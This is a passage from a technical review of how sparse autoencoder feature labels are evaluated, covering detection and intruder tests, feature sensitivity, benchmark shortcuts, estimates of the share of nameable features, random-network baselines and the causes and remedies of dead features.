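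Testing a label on equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts also doesn't show how it would perform on ordinary text. Suppose another feature's label had the same two rates, but the feature was active on only 1 text in 100. Among 10,000 texts, the label would correctly pick out 64 of the 100 activating texts and wrongly pick out 2,376 of the other 9,900, so its precision would be under 3%.

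A harder test is to replace features' real activations in a running model with activations predicted from their labels. If the labels capture the features well, the model should work almost as before. Paulo and Belrose report that their own earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results.

### When the strongest examples mislead

Labels can also be too narrow. Feature 125019 in layer 10 is active on almost all of the study's Korean texts, but its label covers only names, numbers and terms related to King Sejong, the Joseon dynasty and the invention of the Korean alphabet. In the detection test, the model identified only 2 of the 50 activating texts, with no false positives. This gave a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.04 and an F1 of 0.08.

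The label went wrong because it came from the strongest examples. A few of those concern the alphabet, but the feature also activates, more weakly, on Korean text about other subjects. The same happened with a feature specific to Thai, whose label describes politeness markers in Japanese and Korean. Across all 540 features and both tests, precision averaged 0.85 and recall 0.64, which fits this explanation, because a label based on the strongest examples tends to describe only part of what activates the feature.

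Some researchers therefore show the labelling model examples from several levels of activation strength. This may make its labels vaguer, since *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* cites evidence that giving the model more context can have that effect.

A feature may also respond to something unrelated to its label. The "coffee feature" in the title of Ronge and colleagues' paper also activates on "coffins", which starts with the same four letters. Such a mistake would barely change the label's score in the usual tests. If 2 of the 50 activating texts were about coffins and the rest were about coffee, the label "coffee" would lose only two percentage points of accuracy. We can't judge from one example how common this problem is. Ronge and colleagues also had difficulty telling features with similar themes apart.

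### Similar texts that leave a feature off

A label can describe every text that activates a feature and still mislead readers, because the feature may not activate on every text that fits the label. For example, we can't tell whether a feature labelled "harmful requests" activates on all harmful requests by looking only at texts that activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

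They measured this without labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating examples and asked it to write 10 new texts of the same kind. For a feature that responds to watermelons, the model might write about a watermelon-eating contest. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the feature is active. In early trials, the researchers also included a written description of the feature in the prompt, but this made the new texts less likely to activate it. They believe some descriptions were too general.

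Tian and colleagues' main test used a dictionary of about 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they examined, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test. Only 82 of these, about 6%, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of the 82 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. They nevertheless say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

The share in the whole dictionary could differ, because the researchers kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they started with. They removed rare features and those that often stopped activating when an example was shortened to about 20 tokens. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler features.

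The new texts might have failed to activate a feature because they were poor imitations. To check, the researchers had people compare texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. People rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. They considered only one of the 62 unrelated.

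Detection rarely reveals low sensitivity because its non-activating texts are usually chosen at random. If a feature is labelled "watermelons", few random texts will mention them, so the test will include few texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

Low sensitivity means low recall, so it matters for concept coverage as well as for labelling. A feature could have an accurate-looking label and still fail to count as a match for "watermelon". Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven dictionary designs.

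### Describing what a feature does to the output

The labels so far describe only the texts on which a feature is active. Output-based descriptions are meant to cover what the feature makes the model do.

Researchers can test a label by strengthening the feature while the model is running and scoring how well the label predicts the change in output. Andrylie and colleagues strengthened groups of features specific to one language, and the model often switched to that language partway through a text. Stronger interventions made the switch more likely but also produced more incoherent text. Ronge and colleagues similarly found that the effect of strengthening a feature depended on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context.

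Another approach reads the effect from the model's weights, without running any text. Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every token *t* in its vocabulary a score by comparing the final activation with a stored vector **u**ₜ. It also has a vector **e**ₜ that represents each token when it enters the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares both kinds of vector with a feature's weights:

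$$\text{input score of token } t = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_t \qquad \text{output score of token } t = N(\mathbf{d}_i) \cdot \mathbf{u}_t$$

Here **w**ᵢ contains the encoder weights of feature *i*, **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction, and *N* is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. Tokens with high input scores tend to switch the feature on, and the feature makes tokens with high output scores more likely. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the top output tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

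The researchers counted a feature as having a clear token meaning if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. To test whether these features affected the output as expected, they switched off 100 of them in each tested layer and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. For comparison, they also switched off a feature that was active at the same place but had no clear token meaning.

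Switching off the feature with a clear meaning had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for these features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This is good evidence that the top tokens reflect a real effect on the output.

The method works for only some features. In the two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features met the criteria, which used thresholds the researchers chose. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers had clear input tokens but almost never clear output tokens, and the reverse was true in late layers. A feature may also influence which earlier tokens the model attends to, and this effect may not appear in its list of input or output tokens.

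Two Korean features in Llama 3.2 1B show that weight-based descriptions can help but sometimes fail. Feature 67845 in layer 12 also has a label about King Sejong, with which the testing model recognised only 6% of the texts that activate the feature. Its top output tokens include "Korea", "Korean", "Seoul" and "Kim", which suggest a much broader meaning. For feature 125019, whose label had a recall of 0.04, the top tokens include "Mori", "Petty" and "Touch", which suggest no particular meaning.

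### Training a model to describe features

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to describe a feature from its direction alone. They gave the model a fixed prompt asking for a description and added the feature's direction to its activations on part of that prompt:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}$$

In this formula, **h** is the original activation, *n̄* is the average length of the activations on that part of the prompt, and α sets how strongly to add the direction. The researchers then trained the later layers of the model to produce the feature's existing label. For each dictionary, they used 12,000 to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels. After training, the model can describe new features without searching a large collection of text for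 examples.

They tested the models on features left out of training and had a language model judge whether each new description agreed with the existing label. The best results came from Gemma 3 27B, using directions from layer 16 and 48,000 training features:

| Test features | Descriptions that agree with the existing label |
|---|---|
| Same label quality as in training | 52.3% |
| Stricter label quality | 56.1% |
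| Stricter label quality, early in the dictionary | 80.5% |

The last group probably did better because the dictionary's Matryoshka design prioritizes features near its start. Smaller models and later layers did much worse. With Gemma 3 1B at layer 22 and 12,000 training features, agreement on the first group was 3.9%.

Meng and colleagues point out that agreement with an existing label does not prove that a description is correct. The existing labels came from the examples that activate each feature most strongly, so a model that learns to reproduce the labels could also learn their mistakes. The researchers kept only features with specific labels and consistent examples, which makes the comparison more reliable but does not show how well the method describes features that are hard to label.

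The method may still be useful because applying it takes few resources. The trained model can also describe features from a different language model, after the researchers fit a simple conversion between the two models' activations. Fitting the conversion requires ordinary text but no new labels.

### Picking the odd one out

When a label fails a test, we can't tell whether the feature has no clear meaning or the labelling model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by not using labels. In their main test, intruder detection, a judge reads five short texts. Four activate the feature, and the judge has to find the one that doesn't. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

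The researchers highlight the tokens on which the feature is active in the four activating texts, and random tokens in the intruder. The four activating texts all come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strength, so the researchers can also check whether weaker activations are harder to interpret.

The test uses a different idea of interpretability, in which a feature is interpretable if a person can tell its activating examples from others, even if the person can't say what they have in common. For example, many people could sort "spiky" pictures from others before finding a word for the difference. A feature that people can recognise but not name would count as interpretable here, but it might not count towards the nameable share, and its entry in Chalmers's concept log would stay blank.

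Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges for 105 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other texts had the strongest activations. To test whether a language model could replace them, they ranked the features by how often each judge succeeded and compared the rankings. The human ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

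On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are less certain because each person saw only three to five sets of texts per feature. People usually scored higher than Claude, which suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns too complicated for people to see. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time and agreed much less with the human judges.

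A variation of the test checks whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. All five texts activate the feature, but one activates it much more strongly or weakly than the others. If the feature only marked a concept as present or absent, the texts should look alike and the judge should do no better than chance. With four of the strongest examples and one of the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. With four of the weakest and one of the strongest, it found the odd one about 13% of the time, which is below chance. The strong examples evidently share something that the weak ones lack, so one short label may not describe both.

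Paulo and Belrose also compared their intruder scores with other tests of the same features. The correlation was 0.77 for fuzzing but only 0.48 for detection. It was 0.78 for a method that needs less compute, which uses a small model to turn each text into a vector and checks whether activating examples lie close together. This method worked well only after they trained the small model for the task.

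### Passing the test without reading the label

A score should measure how much a label helps someone predict a feature. Chen found that some test sets contain patterns that reveal the answers without the label. He studied 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small.

The activating texts in these runs were 17 tokens long. The software had cut each one around the feature's strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the feature was most active on the ninth token, the middle one. The middle token was therefore almost always marked in activating texts and almost never in the others.

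Chen compared the language models' answers with those of two simple rules that ignore both the label and the words. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models reading the label | 0.838 |
| Answer "yes" if the middle token is marked | 0.979 |
| Answer according to the number of marks | 0.969 |

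The second rule works because the software put more marks on non-activating texts, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 on activating ones.

The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If the marks on non-activating texts had been in random positions instead, the first rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. This uncertainty affects the rule based on the number of marks less, because that rule doesn't depend on their positions.

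Other test sets had different shortcuts. In texts prepared with the current version of delphi, every non-activating text has a mark at the same position, and a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. In OpenAI's simulation data for 400 neurons, the five texts with the strongest activations always come first. Predicting that the neuron is active throughout those five gives a correlation of 0.227, higher than the 0.160 GPT-4 achieved using the labels. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have used this shortcut.

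To check whether language models use the middle-token rule, Chen searched the stored fuzzing runs for the first 50 features for cases in which the rule gives the wrong answer. Each of the three language models had 16 such cases, made up of 11 activating texts whose middle token was unmarked and five non-activating texts whose middle token was marked. The models accepted 9 or 10 of the activating texts and rejected all five non-activating ones. They seem not to have followed the rule, though 16 cases are very few. Their accuracy tended to be higher on features for which counting marks worked well, so they may have counted marks.

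Chen also tested whether the shortcuts change which features look best. He used Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers, to compare simulation scores on Neuronpedia's texts with scores on new texts. Across 49 features, the average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts to 0.331 on the new ones, but the two rankings correlated at 0.732. Part of the fall could be because the new texts were longer and included a larger share of random passages. The test did not show that the shortcut had reordered the features, but with one model and 49 features it could have missed a modest effect.

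To fix the middle-token problem, Chen cut the new texts so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. A rule that always picks the middle then scored almost zero, but labels still helped. Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Such tests can therefore measure whether a label carries information, provided that the answer can't be guessed from the texts alone.

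For fuzzing, the marks need repairing too. Chen proves that the best possible rule that reads only the marks has a balanced accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2}\,(1 + D)$$

where *D* measures how differently the marks fall on activating and non-activating texts, from 0 if the patterns are the same to 1 if they never overlap. Copying the pattern of marks from a random activating text onto each non-activating text would make *D* zero and reduce every such rule to guessing. Chen has not yet built a test set this way. Until better test sets exist, he recommends publishing the score of the best rule that ignores the label next to every label's score.

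Intruder detection may need similar checks, because its highlighted tokens are also chosen at random in one text but not in the others. Detection doesn't highlight tokens, so it gives a rule no highlights to exploit, but of all the tests it agreed least with Paulo and Belrose's own judgements.

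## What share of features can people name?

Published figures for the share of features people can name range from about a quarter to about two thirds. The studies selected features in different ways and applied different tests, so these figures don't measure the same quantity. Many studies report only an average label score instead of a share.

### Early ratings

Bricken and colleagues had one of their researchers rate features and neurons from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, without knowing which were which. For each item, the rater looked at examples from one range of activation strength, proposed an interpretation and scored how well the evidence supported it. The median score was 12 for features, close to the top of the scale, and 0 for neurons, which meant that the rater could not think of any interpretation. More than half of the feature ratings were above 8, which the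 researchers subjectively regarded as quite interpretable. Hiding the source of each item made the comparison with neurons fair, but we don't know whether a second person would have given the same scores.

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, using a language model to write and test the labels. The features scored higher on average, which is a reason to study them instead of neurons, but there could still be many features that nobody can name. The researchers chose the study's best-known examples, the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others, because they had straightforward interpretations, and warn that these four are not representative.

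### Shares from newer dictionaries

Three studies from earlier sections give enough information to work out a share:

| Study | Model | Features examined | Rater | Pass mark | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | Features in several layers | None (a rule applied to the weights) | Top tokens are similar and stand out | About 25% |
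| Andrylie and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 540 dense, language-specific features | Language model | Accuracy of 0.75 in detection | 50% |
| Tian and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 2,061 features left after filtering | Language model | Score of 0.9 | 65% |

The first figure is low partly because the rule detects only features tied to particular tokens. A feature for sarcasm could fail it and still be easy to name. The second figure follows from the median accuracy of 0.75, since half of the features score at least the median.

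The third figure depends heavily on the filter, which removed 7,939 of the original 10,000 features. The share of the original 10,000 would be between 13%, if none of the removed features would have passed, and 93%, if all of them would have.

### Why an average score is not a share

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced eight tests for comparing dictionaries and applied them to more than 200. In one test, GPT-4o-mini labels 1,000 live features from each dictionary, then uses each label to predict which of 14 texts activate the feature. The dictionary's score is the average accuracy of these predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calls this measure an average precision but gives a formula for accuracy.

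An average of 0.80 means that the judge was right about 80% of the texts, not that 80% of the features have good labels. Calculating the share of features with good labels requires each feature's score and a pass mark *τ*, as with the MATCHScore. Suppose every feature in one dictionary scores 0.80, while in another 60% score 1.00 and 40% score 0.50. Both averages are 0.80, but a pass mark of 0.75 gives shares of 100% and 60%, and a pass mark of 0.85 gives 0% and 60%.

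An average does put a lower limit on the share. If a fraction *p* of the features pass, the average is highest when those features all score 1 and the rest fall just short of the pass mark. The average *m* therefore can't exceed *p* + (1 − *p*)*τ*, which gives:

$$p \ge \frac{m-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

If the average score is 0.90, at least two thirds of the features score 0.7 or higher, and at least half score 0.8 or higher. The average alone guarantees almost nothing about how many features reach a pass mark of 0.9 or more.

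The mix of texts in a test also affects what a pass mark means. In SAEBench, ten of the 14 texts are random and four activate the feature. If none of the random texts activates it, a judge that always answers "not active" scores 0.71. A label that fits only two of the four activating texts, with no false alarms, scores 12 out of 14, or 0.86. On a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, the same label would score 0.75. With a pass mark of 0.8, it would pass the first test but fail the second.

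Short tests also add noise. Suppose a label lets the judge classify 70% of texts correctly in the long run. Its chance of reaching 0.8 by luck is 16% on 14 texts and about 2% on 100.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the average label score generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The average doesn't show whether more features became nameable or the labels of already nameable features improved.

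### Rating only the features that pass a filter

A sample can also exclude difficult features before anyone rates them. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on Llama 3.2 1B. Its method takes each token's activation from the layer that matters most to the model's next prediction, instead of from one fixed layer. GPT-4o rated 100 features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activating examples were. The average was 4.44, compared with 4.15 for an ordinary TopK dictionary.

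A rating of 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions, 4 means one or two exceptions, and 3 means quite a few. If the pass mark is 4, an average of 4.44 implies that at least 72 of the 100 features passed. This doesn't necessarily mean that people can name at least 72% of the dictionary.

However, the 100 features came from a pool of 5,319, or 32% of the dictionary. The researchers call these the interpretable features, but they chose them by activity, before anyone had checked whether a feature's examples had anything in common. Each feature needed activations above 15 and at least four active contexts in 10 million tokens of text. Nearly all the excluded features also activated at least once, since 99.8% of the dictionary did.

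Suppose people could name 90% of the features in the pool and 40% of those outside it. The share for the whole dictionary would be:

$$0.32 \times 90\% + 0.68 \times 40\% = 56\%$$

A sample from the pool alone would give about 90%. The 40% is invented, and people might be able to name a larger share of the excluded features. But strong activations are usually easier to interpret than weak ones, so filtering by strength probably raises the measured share.

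Zeng and colleagues also had people rate 100 features with the same instructions. Their scores were identical to GPT-4o's for 91 features and differed by one point for seven. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubric much as people do, but it does not correct for the filter. The rubric is also lenient in that a feature responding mainly to punctuation, numbers, function words, fragments or noise can still score 5 if its pattern is clear. GPT-4o classified 23 of the 100 features this way. Neither GPT-4o nor the human raters tested their descriptions on new texts.

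### Correcting for a small sample and an imperfect judge

Even a properly random sample leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a researcher samples 100 features and 70 of them get labels that pass. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true shares that fit this result reasonably well. With *p̂* for the observed share, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

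$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If people can name 70 of 100 randomly sampled features, the 95% confidence interval for the share they can name in the whole dictionary runs from about 60% to 78%. If they can name 700 of 1,000, it runs from about 67% to 73%. A random sample of 100 features is about as informative about a dictionary of 34 million features as about one of 16,000.

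The interval assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the judge accepts 90% of good labels and 40% of bad ones. If the true share of features with good labels is *p*, the judge will accept

$$0.9p + 0.4(1-p)$$

Setting this equal to the observed 70% gives:

$$p = \frac{0.7-0.4}{0.9-0.4} = 0.6$$

Of 100 features, 60 have good labels, and the judge accepts 54 of them. The other 40 have bad labels, and the judge accepts 16 of those. The judge therefore accepts 70 labels in total, although only 60 of the 100 are good.

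The correction also widens the interval, even if we know the judge's error rates exactly. Applying it to both ends of the 60% to 78% range gives about 41% to 76%. If the judge accepted 60% of bad labels instead of 40%, the same observed 70% would imply a true share of only 33%.

Researchers therefore need to know how often the judge accepts bad labels. The 91% agreement in *ScopeSAE* does not measure this, because it combines good and bad features in one figure. If nearly all the features in a sample are easy, a judge that accepts everything will agree with people nearly all the time. Researchers can easily produce labels that should fail by giving each feature another feature's label, as Chen did. But a judge may reject "watermelons" for a feature about tax law and still accept a label that is only slightly wrong, so this method probably underestimates the error rate.

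### Nameable features in random networks

A more serious difficulty is that a feature can have an accurate label without representing anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training dictionaries on networks with random weights. They used the Pythia models, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

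- the ordinary trained model
- the model with its original random weights, before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that "dog" had no consistent representation

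For each dictionary, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and then tested the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in smaller models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

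Random networks can produce nameable features because text itself has structure. A random network still turns "dog" into a consistent vector, and a dictionary can learn a feature that activates on that token. More generally, if an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a matrix **W** of random weights gives another sum with the same few terms:

$$\mathbf{W}(f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2) = f_1(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{d}_1) + f_2(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{d}_2)$$

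Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random layers can make activations sparser than their inputs. They did not determine which effect matters more.

The labels in a random network may be correct. The objection is that a high nameable share, even if accurate, is weak evidence that a dictionary has found what the model learned.

To look for a difference that label scores miss, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If *q*ₜ is the fraction of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples, the entropy is:

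$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as we would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties. It tended to be lower in the random models and did not rise in this way.

However, entropy can't replace the label score, because the control's features were active on unrelated tokens and so had high entropy too. A feature with both a good label and high entropy is better evidence of learning than a feature with only one of them.

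### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues (February 2026) kept the language model trained and made part of the dictionary random instead. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can turn by at most about 37 degrees.
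- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the directions.

The main tests used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. For 200 random live features from each dictionary, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 strong examples and then classified 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts. With the BatchTopK design, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. That gap is too small to interpret with confidence. If individual feature scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0 to 0.04.

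The soft-frozen result is striking because the features' directions can turn only slightly from their random starting points. The researchers calculate that, if a concept's direction is unrelated to those starting points, the chance that any of the 73,728 features could turn far enough to match it is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. But the encoder in this version trains freely, and it determines which texts activate a feature. A label describes those texts, so a good score shows that the activation pattern is understandable but gives almost no information about the direction.

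The frozen encoder is a harder test for this reason, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. By the lower limit worked out above, at least about two thirds of the fully trained dictionary's features must have reached 0.7. The share of features that meet a stated pass mark therefore clearly separates these two dictionaries. But 30% is high for features whose activation patterns are largely random, so a nameable share at this pass mark is better compared with that baseline than with zero.

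The researchers also compared the dictionaries on measures that don't use labels. These are averages over three training runs with the BatchTopK design:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
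| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The editing test might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in while leaving its answer about the language spoken there unchanged.

Variance explained most reliably separates fully trained dictionaries from random baselines. Across two language models and several dictionary designs, the fully trained version was significantly better on this measure in all 30 comparisons, versus 21 of 30 for detecting a concept with one feature and 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore too strong to say that random baselines "match" trained dictionaries, though some of the differences are small. The researchers' test on artificial data also showed that variance explained can be high even when a dictionary misses most of the true directions.

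### How researchers defend sparse autoencoders

One reply is that trained models do score higher when the comparison covers more measures. In March 2025, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues added a test to *SAEBench* (2024), their online post about the benchmark of the same name. The test compared dictionaries for the trained and untrained versions of Pythia 1B. The trained model generally scored significantly higher, except on a measure of whether switching off the features for one concept harms only that concept's probe. The researchers caution that most of their measures are meant for comparing dictionaries on the same model. For example, probes on an untrained model start with much lower accuracy, so they have less to lose.

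The choice of random network may explain part of the disagreement with Heap and colleagues. They found that an untrained model, which still has its original random weights, was less similar to the trained model than one given new random weights at the trained weights' scale. The SAEBench test used only an untrained model, which may be an easier baseline to beat.

Another defence is that a dictionary's features might be meaningful as a group even if single features are not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with the five-feature measure. The best partly random dictionary came within 3% to 8% of the fully trained one, depending on the model, layer and design. They consider this evidence against the defence, but five features is a small group, and the trained dictionary still did better.

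The critics don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail. Heap and colleagues say that dictionaries may well capture more in trained models than in random ones, but that average label scores are not enough to show it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests. They recommend training the three partly random versions alongside any new dictionary, with the same data and settings, and comparing each measure separately. To do this for the nameable share, researchers would label a random sample of features from each version, score the labels with the same judge and pass mark, and publish all the shares.

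## How do dead, dense and duplicate features change the share?

The nameable share can be a percentage of all entries in a dictionary, of only the live features, or of the features weighted by how often they activate. The same labels can give very different percentages depending on this choice.

### Three denominators

Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was not active on any of a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, the share of dead features in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet rose steeply with size. The table below assumes, for illustration, that people could name 70% of the live features in each dictionary:

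| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Named share of live features (assumed) | Named share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 70% | 69% |
| 4 million | 35% | 70% | 46% |
| 34 million | 65% | 70% | 25% |

In this example, only the number of entries that never activate changes, so it would be wrong to conclude from the last column alone that features become harder to name as dictionaries grow.

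Live features are usually the better denominator for the share of features people can name, because a dead feature has no examples to label and adds nothing to any reconstruction. Counting all entries makes more sense for judging how well training used the dictionary's capacity.

Both of these counts give every feature equal weight. Smith and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because a dictionary pays no price for having very active features that nobody understands. They explored weighting each feature's label score by how often the feature activates. We can do the same for the nameable share. If *ω*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which feature *i* is active, then:

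$$\text{weighted nameable share} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{named}} \omega_i}{\sum_{i} \omega_i}$$

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 live features. Ten of them are each active on 30% of tokens, and nobody can name them. The other 990 are each active on 0.3% of tokens, and people can name 70% of them. The ordinary share is 693 out of 1,000, or 69%. But the ten dense features account for about half of all activations, so the share weighted by activations is 35%. This weighted share is also the proportion of entries in Chalmers's concept log that would have a name.

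### Why features die

A feature that is off has no effect on the reconstruction, so training provides no signal for adjusting its weights. A feature that is off on every input therefore stays off unless something else in the dictionary changes.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares dictionaries trained with identical settings on many different models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, another protein model, the rate ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. The researchers therefore looked for the cause in the activations.

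In the layers with many dead features, a few of the numbers in the activation are large and almost the same on every input. Let **μ** be the average activation. At the start of training all the offsets are zero, so the value of feature *i* before the ReLU step is:

$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the input. In the researchers' example, one number in the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature's random starting weight for that number can therefore determine, before training begins, whether the feature is always off or always on. A weight of −0.01 starts the feature at −10, and the other numbers can't raise it above zero, while a weight of +0.01 starts it at +10, so it is always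 on.

The severity of the problem depends on the ratio γ = ‖**μ**‖/‖**σ**‖, where **σ** contains the standard deviation of each number in the activation. If the variation is roughly normal, the expected share of features that are stuck below zero at the start is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *C* is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 activations. In a TopK dictionary, a feature must also rank among the *k* most active of *n* features on at least one input. When γ is large, this raises the expected share of dead features to about

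$$\Phi\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

When γ is 15, roughly its value for AlphaFold3, and 64 of 8,192 features are active at a time, the formulas give dead-feature shares of 39% and 98%. The researchers measured 98% on AlphaFold3 at the start of training. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for the first kind of death and 0.89 for the second.

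Training revives some of these features. Those above zero but outranked recover fairly quickly, because the features that outrank them become less active. Those stuck below zero recover only once the dictionary's starting point approaches the average activation. This starting point is the same for every input, and this design also subtracts it from the input. In artificial data with γ at 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million training steps.

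### How researchers revive them

The older remedies give dead features a training signal. Resampling periodically resets their weights to point toward activations that the dictionary reconstructs badly. An auxiliary loss trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the active features missed.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die without measures to prevent it. They used an auxiliary loss and initialized each feature's encoder weights in line with its direction, and only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 were dead. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than the 12 million in the Claude dictionary, which is twice the size. A large dictionary can therefore avoid a high death rate.

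The auxiliary loss also worked well on a smaller scale in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies medical search. In a dictionary of 9,216 features for Gemini text embeddings, it reduced the average number of dead features from 2,713 to 38. Without the auxiliary loss, allowing 256 active features per text instead of 64 reduced the average to 374.

Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss helps less when γ is high, because it gives no signal to features stuck below zero. Their own remedy is to subtract the average activation from the start. On a middle layer of ESM3, the results at the end of training were:

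| Remedy | Dead features |
|---|---|
| None | About 75% |
| Auxiliary loss | About 25% |
| Subtracting the average activation | Near zero |

On AlphaFold3, subtracting the average reduced the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. On the genomic model Evo1, 58% of features were still dead after training even with this step. Four of the 4,096 principal directions in Evo1's activations contain 99% of the variance, so features that point in other directions never rank high enough to activate. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction eliminated these dead features.

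The revived features also raised concept coverage. The researchers checked their ESM3 dictionaries against 187 biological concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot, and counted a concept as covered if at least one feature had an F1 above 0.7:

| Features | Covered without subtracting the average | Covered after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 (33%) | 100 (53%) |
| 4,096 | 69 (37%) | 121 (65%) |
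| 8,192 | 73 (39%) | 127 (68%) |

The smallest dictionary with this correction covered more concepts than the largest one without it, so dead features can be one reason for low coverage.

### Dead or only rare?

A feature that does not activate in a sample may just be rare. If a feature is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, and its activations are independent of each other, the chance that it stays off throughout a sample of *N* tokens is:

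$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

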